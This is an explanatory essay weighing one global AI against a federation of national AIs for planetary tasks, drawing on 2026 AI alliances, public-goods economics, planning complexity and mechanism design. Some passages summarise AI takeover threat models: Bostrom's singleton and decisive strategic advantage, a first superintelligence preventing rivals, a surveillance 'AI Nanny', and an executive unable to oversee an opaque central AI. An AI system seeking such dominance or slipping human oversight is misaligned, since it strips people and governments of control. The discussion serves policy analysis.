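# One Global AI or a Federation of National AIs: Which Would Better Coordinate Planetary Tasks?

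## The two architectures and where the question comes from

No government can solve some problems alone, such as epidemics, greenhouse gas emissions or an asteroid on course for Earth. These are planetary-scale tasks, meaning their success depends on actions or effects across most of the world. Governments now handle them through treaties, international agencies and a good deal of improvisation. As AI systems take on more planning and technical work, writers on AI have asked what kind of AI could coordinate the response, whether one system for the whole world or many national systems that work together when a task requires it. No system of either kind does this today, so much of the debate is about designs, and current AI and institutions provide only indirect evidence.

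If a new respiratory virus first appeared in a handful of hospital patients in a port city, a single global AI would analyze the hospital's records alongside the sewage samples, flight bookings and pharmacy sales it already collects from every other country. It would spot the cluster, estimate how fast the virus spreads and work out one plan for the world, covering which airports screen passengers, which factories switch to vaccine production and who gets the first doses. Someone would then approve the plan, unless the system had standing permission to go ahead. Ministries and hospitals everywhere would follow its instructions.

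Under a federation of national AIs, the patient records never leave the country. The national AI detects the cluster and sends whatever its government has agreed to share, perhaps the virus's genome and daily case counts. A coordinator (the system or body that divides a task, passes information and reconciles plans) combines this with reports from other members. It may suggest that one country test a vaccine while another prepares to make it. Each government can accept its part, bargain over it or refuse. Its own AI directs the response at home, and when the epidemic ends, the members can close the channels between them.

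The two designs differ in who sees the data, who draws up the plan and who can reject it. The last step is much the same in both, because local nurses give the injections.

A single global AI is one system, or many copies under one final authority, that coordinates tasks for the whole world. A federation of national AIs is a group of separately controlled national systems that act together under agreed rules and keep the ability to leave. Separability means a member's practical ability to leave and keep working, not just its legal right to leave. A state may have the legal right to quit a joint system and still be stuck in it if its hospitals would stop working the next day.

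### Building, running and having the last word

People who argue about whose AI a system is tend to confuse three questions. The first is who builds it, which includes training the model and making the chips. The second is who runs it, meaning who operates the computers and gives the system its daily work. The third is who has final authority to overrule it, change it or cut it off.

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes a case in which a government department had the final say over AI models that a private company had built and was running. On June 13, 2026, the US Department of Commerce gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide instead of building the access controls in the time allowed. Users in other countries had no say.

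Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, show the opposite pattern. Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi already run all over the world, and a 2026 commentary in Caixin Global points out that nobody can recall the weights after release. A ministry in Nairobi or Lima could run one on its own machines, and the laboratory that built it could not shut it off. The ministry would still need chips, which a state can count and stop at a border. But a chip embargo works more slowly than cutting a connection, because machines already in place keep running.

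García-Herrero and Dutta argue that only the United States and China come near to controlling every layer of AI production, from minerals to finished models. Other states can write rules, but a supplier can ignore the rules of a customer with nowhere else to go. García-Herrero and Dutta propose that these states pool a modest amount of computing power, enough to keep critical work running through a disruption. They call this programmable sovereignty, and claim only that it would make dependence reversible, so that a country could withstand a cut-off and negotiate to restore access. If they are right, members of a federation would not each need to build a frontier AI. They cite existing schemes as precedents, including Europe's shared supercomputers, but acknowledge that each supplies only part of this arrangement.

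People can also have formal authority over an AI without being able to exercise it well. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Wisconsin scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) imagined a corporation called Omniscience that gives everyone an electronic companion connected to one central server. The server learns from billions of conversations and builds a model of human society too intricate for any person to follow. The chief executive, unable to understand the model, simply tells the server to maximize profits. The executive still formally has the last word, but a person who cannot tell what a system is proposing will struggle to know when to overrule it. That would apply to a health minister facing a national AI as much as to the head of a global one.

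### From one model to a loose network

The two architectures are regions on a range, and four points along it are enough for most purposes.

| Arrangement | How it would handle an epidemic | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| One model | One system reads all the data and issues one plan | Whoever controls that system |
| One authority, many copies | A copy in each region works on local data; the centre can correct or stop any copy | The central authority |
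| Federation with a common coordinator | National systems keep their own data; the coordinator proposes who does what | Each government, over its own system |
| Loose network | National systems swap warnings and strike deals in pairs; nobody reconciles the plans | Each government, with no joint rules to restrain it |

The important difference between the two architectures is whether one authority controls all the systems, not how many systems there are. Suppose thirty countries each have a national AI with its own name and language, but all thirty rent it from one firm that can alter or withdraw the service. They are using a single global AI. If the countries instead download the same open-weight model, run it on their own computers under their own laws, and agree on rules for working together, they have a federation, although a flaw in the shared model would affect all of them.

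An arrangement can also change without anyone amending a treaty. A federation moves toward central control if its members give up their own engineers and data centres because the common service is cheaper. Even a federation contains some hierarchy, because a coordinator has to rank tasks. Its designers would want to keep that hierarchy functional (an ordering of roles, with authority limited to the task) rather than social (a lasting inequality between persons or groups).

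### Singletons, rivals and the number of AIs

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2006 paper *What Is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can control its domain effectively and prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. It could be an AI, a world democracy, a dictatorship or a body of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

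A singleton is therefore different from a single global AI. A worldwide AI that handles only epidemics and that governments can switch off is not a singleton. A federation would be a singleton if no member could break or escape its rules, though it would then hardly count as a federation.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races. But the stability that makes this possible would also protect a bad regime. Bostrom counted a lasting, repressive world government among the existential risks, and the economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. How much this objection matters depends on whether anyone could build a central system that is strong enough to coordinate but can still be removed.

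Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered how such an order might arise. One AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The world would then be unipolar, with one dominant centre of power. If several projects stayed roughly level, it would be multipolar, with several centres of comparable strength. These terms describe how power is distributed among states or projects, but they don't specify how the AI systems are arranged, so one dominant government could run a dozen separate AIs.

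In a book that also first appeared in 2014, Hibbard described a personal discomfort with the choice between one system and several. Hibbard doubted that any list of rules could capture human values, and proposed an AI that learns them statistically and uses them to judge outcomes. In the preface, Hibbard admits that this design is "collectivist and intrusive" and conflicts with Hibbard's somewhat libertarian instincts. Hibbard kept the design because a libertarian approach would set AI systems competing with one another, which might endanger people, and safety limits on the competitors might be hard to enforce.

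The dilemma is between a central system that reaches into everyone's life and a group of rivals that nobody can hold to the rules. No experiment supports this argument, which rests on likely incentives. A federation may not escape the dilemma, even though its members have agreed to cooperate, because states that share virus genomes may also compete over weapons or trade, possibly with the same AI systems. Hibbard's worry about enforcement then applies in full. A federation needs rules that bind members who can leave, without a central enforcer so powerful that the federation becomes a single global AI.

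Five years later Alexey Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, turned the number of AIs into a system of classification. They began with a gap in the research on AI safety. Most proposals were local: they explained how to make one AI safe and did nothing about a dangerous one in the next country. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. The authors sorted the global solutions by how many advanced AIs would end up existing, and arrived at four groups:

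- No AI: a ban, or some other barrier, keeps anyone from building AI of human level or above.
- One AI: the first superintelligent system prevents the creation of others.
- A net of AIs: many systems balance one another and together stop any rogue.
- Humans inside AI: people augment themselves with AI or become part of it.

The "one AI" group includes military takeover, commercial success, a negotiator so skilled that every party wants to hire it, a joint international laboratory, and separate AIs that cooperate and eventually merge. A federation could therefore be a stage on the way to a single global AI. The group also includes the "AI Nanny", proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which uses worldwide surveillance powers to hold off more dangerous AIs. In the version that Turchin and colleagues describe, it does not improve itself.

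They also saw drawbacks. The belief that the first AI can deliver world power gives people a reason to militarize it. A United Nations agency that policed AI by treaty, modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, would need much tighter and faster controls than the inspectorate has, along with authority to use force. They judged that such an agency would amount to a world government built to contain AI.

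The net of AIs is the closest of the four groups to a federation. But Turchin and colleagues were asking how to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI of above-human intelligence, and a set of systems that is good at catching a rogue AI may not be good at allocating vaccines. Knowing how many systems there are is also not enough to know who has final authority over them. Turchin and colleagues left the final choice open because it depended on unknowns such as the speed of AI progress.

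### Two groupings of states in 2026

Companies in the United States and China build today's leading AI, and since late 2025 each government has gathered international partners. The American grouping, Pax Silica, is a non-binding framework that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. About two dozen countries have joined, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Members get access to shared investment projects, and the US government encourages them to coordinate export controls.

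A wider and looser group of 35 signed the US-led AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. The short official text, which Japan's foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, consists of intentions: light regulation, joint research on energy and semiconductors, more cross-border venture capital, and perhaps joint exports of AI technology. It creates no organization and does not mention epidemics, emissions or any other planetary-scale task.

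China's grouping is more formally organized. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were among the signatories. *Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed.

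By November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China's foreign ministry said in the same report that the organization was still being set up. Its planned work includes exchanging technology, aligning national AI strategies and launching joint research, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published by the Russian business site Клерк.ру.

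WAICO is an organization of governments. Neither it nor Pax Silica operates an AI that coordinates anything. The 2026 arrangement, which two hubs influence, is closest to the loose network in the table.

The pull is getting stronger. In August Reuters reported on a draft American letter to the 35 signatories, and The Straits Times ran the story as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The draft warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it, and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change first. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), that commits them to set up working groups.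 The proposed subjects include supply chains and security.

Governments have also taken steps toward cooperation. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. That month, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*).

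Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives within three weeks. It has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres, and its government has a deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chip company Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). It does not produce the core technology it wants, as the British defence institute RUSI notes in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Any supplier of that technology will have some power to withhold it, so joining both initiatives can be read as insurance against depending on a single supplier.

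## What different planetary tasks need from a coordinator

An asteroid on course for Earth, a surviving pocket of polio and a warming atmosphere all threaten people across borders, but they need different kinds of cooperation. One country with a good enough spacecraft could deal with the asteroid, but no country can eradicate polio while the virus still circulates elsewhere. An architecture that suits one task may therefore suit another badly.

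### Best shot, weakest link and sum

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added two other rules. Under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest does. If three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the world gets 16 units under the sum rule, 9 under best shot and 2 under weakest link.

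The economist Scott Barrett applied the same rules to the whole world in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a Resources commentary written soon after the 2007 Bali climate conference. His best-shot case is asteroid deflection. Suppose astronomers give 25 years' warning of an impact that would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Barrett was confident that somebody would pay to stop it, since even a country acting alone would gain more than it spent, leaving only the engineering in doubt.

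Hirshleifer's theory is more pessimistic. It predicts that people under-provide best-shot goods more severely than goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. The two views are compatible. The threat of extinction is an unusually strong incentive to act, whereas a small asteroid heading for a thinly populated coast would give each space power a reason to wait for another to pay. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was worst under best shot and mildest under weakest link. Space agencies are very different from laboratory players, but the result suggests that having several capable parties does not guarantee that one will act.

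A coordinator for a best-shot task mainly has to ensure that someone launches a mission and that someone else has a backup ready. If three missions each have a 0.7 chance of success, and they don't share a flaw or interfere with each other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. A single global AI could assign the missions and split the cost. A federation would have to negotiate both, though its members might be more likely to build three spacecraft with different designs.

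Extra participants make a weakest-link task less likely to succeed. Suppose ten countries must each clear a virus from their territory, and each has a 0.95 chance of succeeding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To raise that chance to 0.95, each country would need about a 0.995 chance of success.

Help also does the most good when it goes to the weakest country. If one of the ten countries has only a 0.5 chance of success, the joint chance that all ten succeed drops to about 0.32. Bringing that country up to the level of the others would restore the joint chance to 0.60, while making one of the strong countries perfect would raise it only to 0.33.

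Smallpox eradication was a task of this type. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett pointed out that the disease might still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around them. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted the world could repeat the achievement after that.

The current test is polio, which remains endemic in its wild form only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Pakistan had recorded 7 cases for the year, compared with 31 in all of 2025, but Afghanistan had recorded 42, up from 21. It describes mostly local obstacles: families who cannot spare a day's earnings to reach a clinic, insecurity, and parents who are tired of repeated polio campaigns when they lack other basic services. Money is also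 short. The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reported a 30 percent funding cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion shortfall through 2029.

A single global AI with authority over budgets could send money and vaccine to Kandahar without waiting for donors to agree, but it would still need local vaccinators whom parents trust. In a federation, the country with the weakest health service may well have the weakest national AI, so stronger members would have to lend it computing power and staff, which would be in their own interest. Under either architecture, a district that turns vaccinators away can block eradication, even if the formal rules give it no veto.

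Greenhouse gas emissions follow the sum rule, and Barrett considers them the hardest of the three cases. To see why, suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 3 and brings each of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten make the cut, each gains 7. A country that skips its cut while the other nine make theirs gains 9. If all ten reason that way, they all skip the cut and gain nothing.

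Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must combine wide participation, incentives to comply and deep cuts. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets, lacked the incentives. Canada had joined it and was more than 30 percent over its limit when Barrett wrote. A better forecast of Canada's emissions would not have changed that. An AI could work out who should cut how much, although a carbon price can also divide the cuts. Enforcement is harder, because governments that would not accept penalties in a treaty seem unlikely to give a single global AI the power to impose them.

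Emergencies often combine several kinds of task. In an epidemic, inventing the vaccine is a best-shot task, spotting outbreaks before they spread is closer to a weakest-link task, and manufacturing doses is a sum task. So it may make sense to choose an architecture separately for each part.

### What a uniform policy costs

Whether every country should follow the same policy is a separate question from how their efforts combine. In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates addressed this question for levels of government within a country in his decentralisation theorem. If a public service affects only the people of one district, and a central supplier would be no cheaper, then letting each district choose how much to provide leaves people at least as well off as providing the same amount everywhere. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) draws from the theorem the rule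 of thumb that each job should go to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs.

Suppose two countries face an epidemic, and the ideal school closure is 2 weeks in one and 6 weeks in the other. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong policy is the square of its distance from the ideal, so big errors do disproportionate harm. A uniform closure of 4 weeks is off by 2 weeks in each country, for a total loss of 2² + 2² = 8. If each country chooses for itself, the loss is zero.

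If the country that reopens after 2 weeks sends infected travelers to its neighbor, its decision has a spillover, meaning an effect on people outside the country. The uniform policy is then worth having only if it prevents cross-border harm greater than 8. This threshold rises with disagreement, from 2 if the countries' ideals were 3 and 5 to 32 if they were 0 and 8.

*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews models with the same trade-off, in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central provision when they are strong. It also describes a compromise, the matching grant, in which a central government pays part of the cost of a local service that benefits the neighbors. A federation could similarly use a common fund to compensate the first country for keeping its schools closed a little longer, without requiring every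 country to follow the same closure date.

However, strong spillovers do not always favor centralization. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) showed that more spillover can shrink the advantage of centralization when separate governments would spend more than a central one. The numbers above can therefore guide what to measure, but they are not enough to choose an architecture.

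### Could one AI set many policies?

The theorem compares local choice with a uniform central policy, but a single global AI could set different policies for different countries. It could close schools for 2 weeks in one country and 6 in the other, then adjust both figures to account for infected travelers. In theory, this works better than either a uniform rule or uncoordinated local choice.

Oates acknowledged that a central government with full information and wide powers could in principle vary its services from place to place. He thought this unlikely because central agencies do not know what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others.

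AI reduces the information problem without removing it. A system that reads every hospital's records could determine how full the wards are, but the records would not show how much lost schooling parents are willing to accept to prevent a death. Someone has to make that judgment for the country. Governments could report it to the AI, but they may have reasons to misstate it. If the AI sets a common policy by averaging two countries' requests, and one country honestly asks for 2, the other can get the 6 it wants by asking for 10.

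Kessler built a version of Oates's theory in which local delegates have reasons to mislead one another about what their districts need. This can lead to overspending and uniform policies, even though nobody has required uniformity. Spending data from American municipalities fit the predicted pattern. Municipal budgets are only an analogy for a global AI, but a faster computer would not make delegates more honest. Honesty is easiest where each country pays for its own policy and affects nobody else, but a central system has little to do in that case.

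The pressure for equal treatment might also persist under a global AI. Parents facing a 6-week closure would want to know why children across the border were back at school after 2 weeks. A national government can at least defend its decision to its own voters. If the people in charge of a global AI respond to complaints by ordering the same rule everywhere, the loss of 8 would return.

### Solar geoengineering: one thermostat, many preferences

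For some tasks, no system can give each country its own policy. Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied form of solar geoengineering, would spread particles about 20 kilometers up to reflect a little sunlight back into space. It could start to lower average temperatures within months, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026). But the cooling would be uneven, and in some regions climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Operators could vary where they release the particles, but could not give neighboring countries separate climates. If one country wanted 2 units of cooling and another wanted 6, a compromise of 4 would leave each country 2 units away from what it wanted, however intelligent the coordinator was.

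The technique is also cheap compared with cutting emissions, so the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on the rest. The economist Martin Weitzman named this problem free-driving.

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this in a laboratory game. Six teams of two people stood in for countries. The ideal total amount of cooling was 2 units for two of the teams, 6 for another two and 10 for the last two. Each team started each round with 150 in play money, paid 4 for each unit of cooling it produced, and lost 10 for each unit the world total was above or below its ideal. The instructions never mentioned climate.

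The six teams together earn the most, 716, at 6 units of cooling. But a team that wants 10 units saves 10 by paying 4, so it gains by adding more. Theory predicts a total of 10 units and joint earnings of 620, or 87 percent of the maximum. The teams averaged 9.8 units and earned 82 percent of the maximum.

In a second version, teams could also pay to warm the planet. Average cooling fell to 5.97, almost the best level of 6, but earnings fell to 34 percent of the maximum. Cooling varied widely between rounds. It hit 6 in only 4.4 percent of them, was at or below zero in about 23 percent, and reached 15 or more in about 16 percent. Most of the loss came from these swings rather than from the money teams spent counteracting each other.

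The game is good evidence for having some kind of coordinator, since one could have prevented the swings. It is weaker evidence about which architecture to choose, because all the teams were the same size and none could threaten trade sanctions or war. The best level of 6 also depends on counting every team equally. The four teams with ideals of 2 and 10 each lose 40 at that level, and a real government in their position might ask why countries should count equally when their populations differ so much.

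Researchers disagree about how likely free-driving is in practice. *The Geoengineering Put*, a 2026 economic model, assumes that the most vulnerable country able to deploy geoengineering sets the temperature for everyone. In the model, the threat of that country acting alone may also push other countries to start a joint program first. Doing so would give them little control over the temperature, because the vulnerable country would top up any program it thought too weak.

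On the other side, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Heyen et al. (2018) modeled countries that can counter others' cooling with deliberate warming. In the model, the countries end up in an escalating clash, a moratorium or a cooperative program, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

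In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) consider a joint program run either by several national operators or by one operator with a shared mandate. They propose particles with a chemical signature, so that any country could sample the stratosphere and trace who had released what. Satellites and other instruments would measure the particle layer, and any government could use those measurements to calculate the layer's cooling effect. Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, which is developing such particles, though they call deployment premature. Their scheme would help either architecture catch cheating, but they accept that technology alone cannot reconcile countries that want different amounts of cooling.

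Leaving would also be dangerous, because if injections stopped abruptly, the cooling would vanish within one to three years and expose the world to the warming it had masked. A federation whose members can leave would therefore need the remaining members to have enough spare aircraft and particles to take over. A single operator would avoid that problem but would need a backup in case it failed.

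Governments have not agreed on whether solar geoengineering should be an option at all. Church (2026), who campaigns against the technology, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026 and that African ministers have backed a permanent non-use agreement. Britain opposes deployment but supports research, and no dedicated international treaty governs that research, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*. An AI instructed to find the best global temperature would assume an answer to the question these governments dispute.

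### Scoring the tasks

The scores below are judgments based on the cases above and the epidemic example. Speed means how quickly the coordinator must act once a problem appears; an electricity grid, which needs a response within seconds, would score higher on speed than every task here. High spillovers strengthen the case for joint decisions. A high need for local knowledge favors national systems, and high disagreement over goals means governments have to settle some of it before any AI can plan.

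| Task | Speed | Spillovers | Local knowledge | Disagreement over goals | What the scores favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | Low with decades of warning, high with months | High | Low | Low | One plan, with an independent backup mission |
| Containing a new epidemic | High | High | High | Medium: how much disruption to accept | Fast shared warnings and national control of the response |
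| Disease eradication | Medium | High | High | Low | Local delivery, with pooled help for the weakest country |
| Cutting emissions | Low | High | High | Medium: mostly over who pays | Joint targets and enforcement, with national choice of methods |
| Solar geoengineering | Low to start, high if injections stop | High | Medium | High | Political agreement before either architecture |

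## Planning with pooled knowledge and with divided knowledge

Suppose hospitals in each of ten countries normally admit four patients a week with unexplained pneumonia, and a new virus adds two more a week in each country. Chance alone would produce six or more cases in a single country about one week in five. But the ten countries together have 60 cases instead of 40, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in ten years. (Both figures assume ordinary cases occur independently of one another.) A planner who sees data from all ten countries can therefore detect an outbreak that would look like normal variation in any one of them.

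A central planner can also detect when plans clash, for instance when three governments are counting on the same vaccine factory. It needs fewer connections as well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that n parties dealing directly with one another need n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately, while a hub needs only n. Thirty countries would need 870 links without a hub and 30 with one.

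Pooling everything is often unnecessary, though. The planner in the pneumonia example needed only ten numbers a week, so a federation with a common coordinator could raise the same alarm if its members reported promptly and honestly. Sending more than counts is harder, because someone has to record the information in a form that other countries' systems can read, and it has to arrive before it goes out of date. A nurse's impression that this week's patients are sicker than their charts suggest may never reach a database. Governments also have reasons to withhold information, since news of an outbreak can drive tourists away.

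### Why separate planners face a harder problem

Computer scientists have studied how much harder planning becomes when no agent can observe everything. In their basic model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single agent gets an incomplete observation of the world at each step, chooses an action and earns a reward. The world then changes, partly at random. A plan specifies an action for every history of observations the agent might have. The best plan earns the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called a finite horizon. In the decentralized version, the Dec-POMDP, several agents receive the same reward, but each sees only its own observations.

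*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard the two problems are in the worst case. Planning is PSPACE-complete with one agent and NEXP-complete with two or more.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning time that can multiply with each unit added to the problem's size. Finding a solution may take far longer. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

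In practice, exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case. For several agents, they most likely take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Bernstein and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method exists for the problem with several agents, whereas for one agent such a method is only improbable.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with time. Suppose two national AIs each learn every day whether local cases are rising or falling, and each then decides whether to keep its country's airports open. Over ten days, each AI could see 2,046 different histories, counting the partial histories from earlier days. A complete plan needs a decision for every history, so each AI has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, a number with 616 digits. An eleventh day roughly doubles the number of digits. A single planner who sees both countries'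 data also has an enormous number of possible plans, but it can make its decisions as the data arrive and ignore every history that did not happen. An AI that cannot see its neighbor's data has to choose actions that fit whatever the neighbor might have seen, and the neighbor has to do the same.

The proof turns this difficulty into a tiling puzzle. Two agents face a huge grid and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may sit side by side. Coin flips pick two squares. Each agent sees only one of them and names a tile for it, and the pair loses if the two tiles break a rule. To be certain of never losing, the agents must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid and both follow it. Eighty coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of about a trillion squares. If the agents could tell each other which squares they had, they would only need to name two tiles that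 go together.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that free communication removes the difference in general. They showed that sharing every observation is at least as good as any other communication policy, because an agent that knows more can still act as it would have with less information. Agents that share everything have the same history, so any plan for the team is also a plan for one agent that sees everything and controls every action. The team's problem is therefore PSPACE-complete too. If the combined observations also reveal the exact state of the world, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, although the number of possible states may still be too large to handle.

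These results rest on the strong assumptions that messages are instant, accurate and carry no penalty, and that all the agents share the same goal, so none has a reason to lie. If sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is NEXP-complete again.

The mathematics is the same no matter who is in charge. In Bernstein and colleagues' model, a single planner writes everyone's instructions in advance, and the problem is hard because the agents must then act without seeing one another's data. A single global AI with copies in thirty countries would face this harder problem whenever its links failed or its data arrived late, while a federation whose members had a common goal and shared everything immediately would face the easier one. The results therefore support good communication, and central authority is only one way to get it.

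They also apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and a federation might not need an exact solution or face the worst case. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that when agents share information in certain ways, a computer can find a nearly optimal team plan in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but far more slowly than exponential time. Agents can also share conclusions instead of data. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents start from a plan designed for fully pooled information and exchange suggested actions. A national AI could recommend closing a port without revealing the patient records behind the advice.

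A federation would still have to decide when its members should share more information. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) estimates how much a team loses by acting on partial information, and its method performed better than earlier planners of the same type in a simulated search for fires. Members could use such an estimate to decide when an emergency justifies sharing records they normally keep private.

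### Coordinating by price

For some tasks, a coordinator doesn't need most of the data. Suppose three countries must cut their combined emissions by 14 units. Cutting x units costs the first country x²/2, the second x² and the third 2x². Costs rise faster than the cuts because each country starts with its cheapest measures. The marginal cost, or the cost per unit of cutting slightly more, is x in the first country, 2x in the second and 4x in the third.

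The coordinator does not know these formulas. It announces a price and asks each country to keep cutting until its marginal cost reaches that price. At a price of 4, the first country cuts 4 units, the second cuts 2 and the third cuts 1. The cuts total only 7 units, so the coordinator raises the price and asks again.

| Price | First country | Second country | Third country | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
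| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

At a price of 8, the cuts reach the target and cost 32, 16 and 8, for a total of 56. If each country had cut an equal share, about 4.67 units, the total would have been about 76.

No other division of the 14 units is cheaper, because all three countries have the same marginal cost at this one. If the first country did one unit less and the third did one more, the total cost would rise from 56 to 58.5. A single global AI that knew all three formulas would find the same division by solving p + p/2 + p/4 = 14. The coordinator found it by asking each country one question per round.

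Someone still has to choose the target of 14, and the division that costs least may not be fair. The first country has cheaper measures, so it would pay four times as much as the third even if the third were richer. A separate payment between them could correct that without changing who makes the cuts.

### When a country exaggerates

In the example, the price is only a signal and each country pays for its own cuts, so the third country has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If it claims that cutting x units costs it 4x² instead of 2x², the coordinator will expect less of it at any price. The price rises to about 8.6, and the cuts become about 8.6, 4.3 and 1.1. The third country's true cost falls from 8 to about 2.3. The other two pay about 7.7 more between them, and the total cost rises from 56 to about 58.

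A single global AI that relied on national reports would make the same mistake. It would use the false formula in its equation and order the same cuts of 8.6, 4.3 and 1.1. It would calculate a total cost of about 60 and conclude, correctly given the figures it had, that no other division was cheaper. More computing power would speed up the calculation without correcting the mistake.

If all three countries doubled their reported costs, the cuts would still be 8, 4 and 2, but the price would be 16. That split would be right, but anyone setting the target would think cutting emissions was twice as expensive as it is.

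Better measurement would help. Satellites and meters can check how much a country emits, and an AI could estimate the cost of cutting from fuel prices, wages and the age of its power stations. Suppose such checks limited the third country's overstatement of its costs to 10 percent. The lie would still save it about 1.2 and shift the burden onto others, but the total would rise by only about 0.06. Either architecture could use these checks. A single global AI might have the authority to demand records from every power station, while members of a federation would have to agree to inspections. In both cases, much of the information would still come from people who gain or lose by what they report.

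Economists call the design of rules for such situations mechanism design. They treat a set of rules as a machine that turns people's messages into an outcome, and they study when honesty is in each person's interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, lists sharing the cost of reducing global warming among the classic cases. One remedy for dishonesty is to attach a drawback to the claim. According to the Nobel Prize website's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, a company that says its emissions are expensive to cut should have to accept a low level of activity, because otherwise every company would say the same.

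Another remedy is to pay countries for their cuts. If a fund paid 8 for each unit, the third country would receive 16 for cuts that cost it 8. Doubling its claimed costs would then reduce its profit from 8 to about 7, because it would sell fewer cuts. It could still gain slightly by exaggerating a little, since that would raise the price of every unit it sold.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how to remove even that temptation. Their method pays each country what its participation saves the others. Without the third country, the other two would have to make all 14 units of cuts themselves, at a cost of about 65.3. When it takes part, they spend 48. So the third country receives the difference, 17.3, and keeps 9.3 after paying for its own cuts. If it reports double its true cost, the others have to spend about 55.7, its payment drops to 9.7, and it keeps only 7.3.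 The lie costs the country about 2, the same amount it adds to the total cost.

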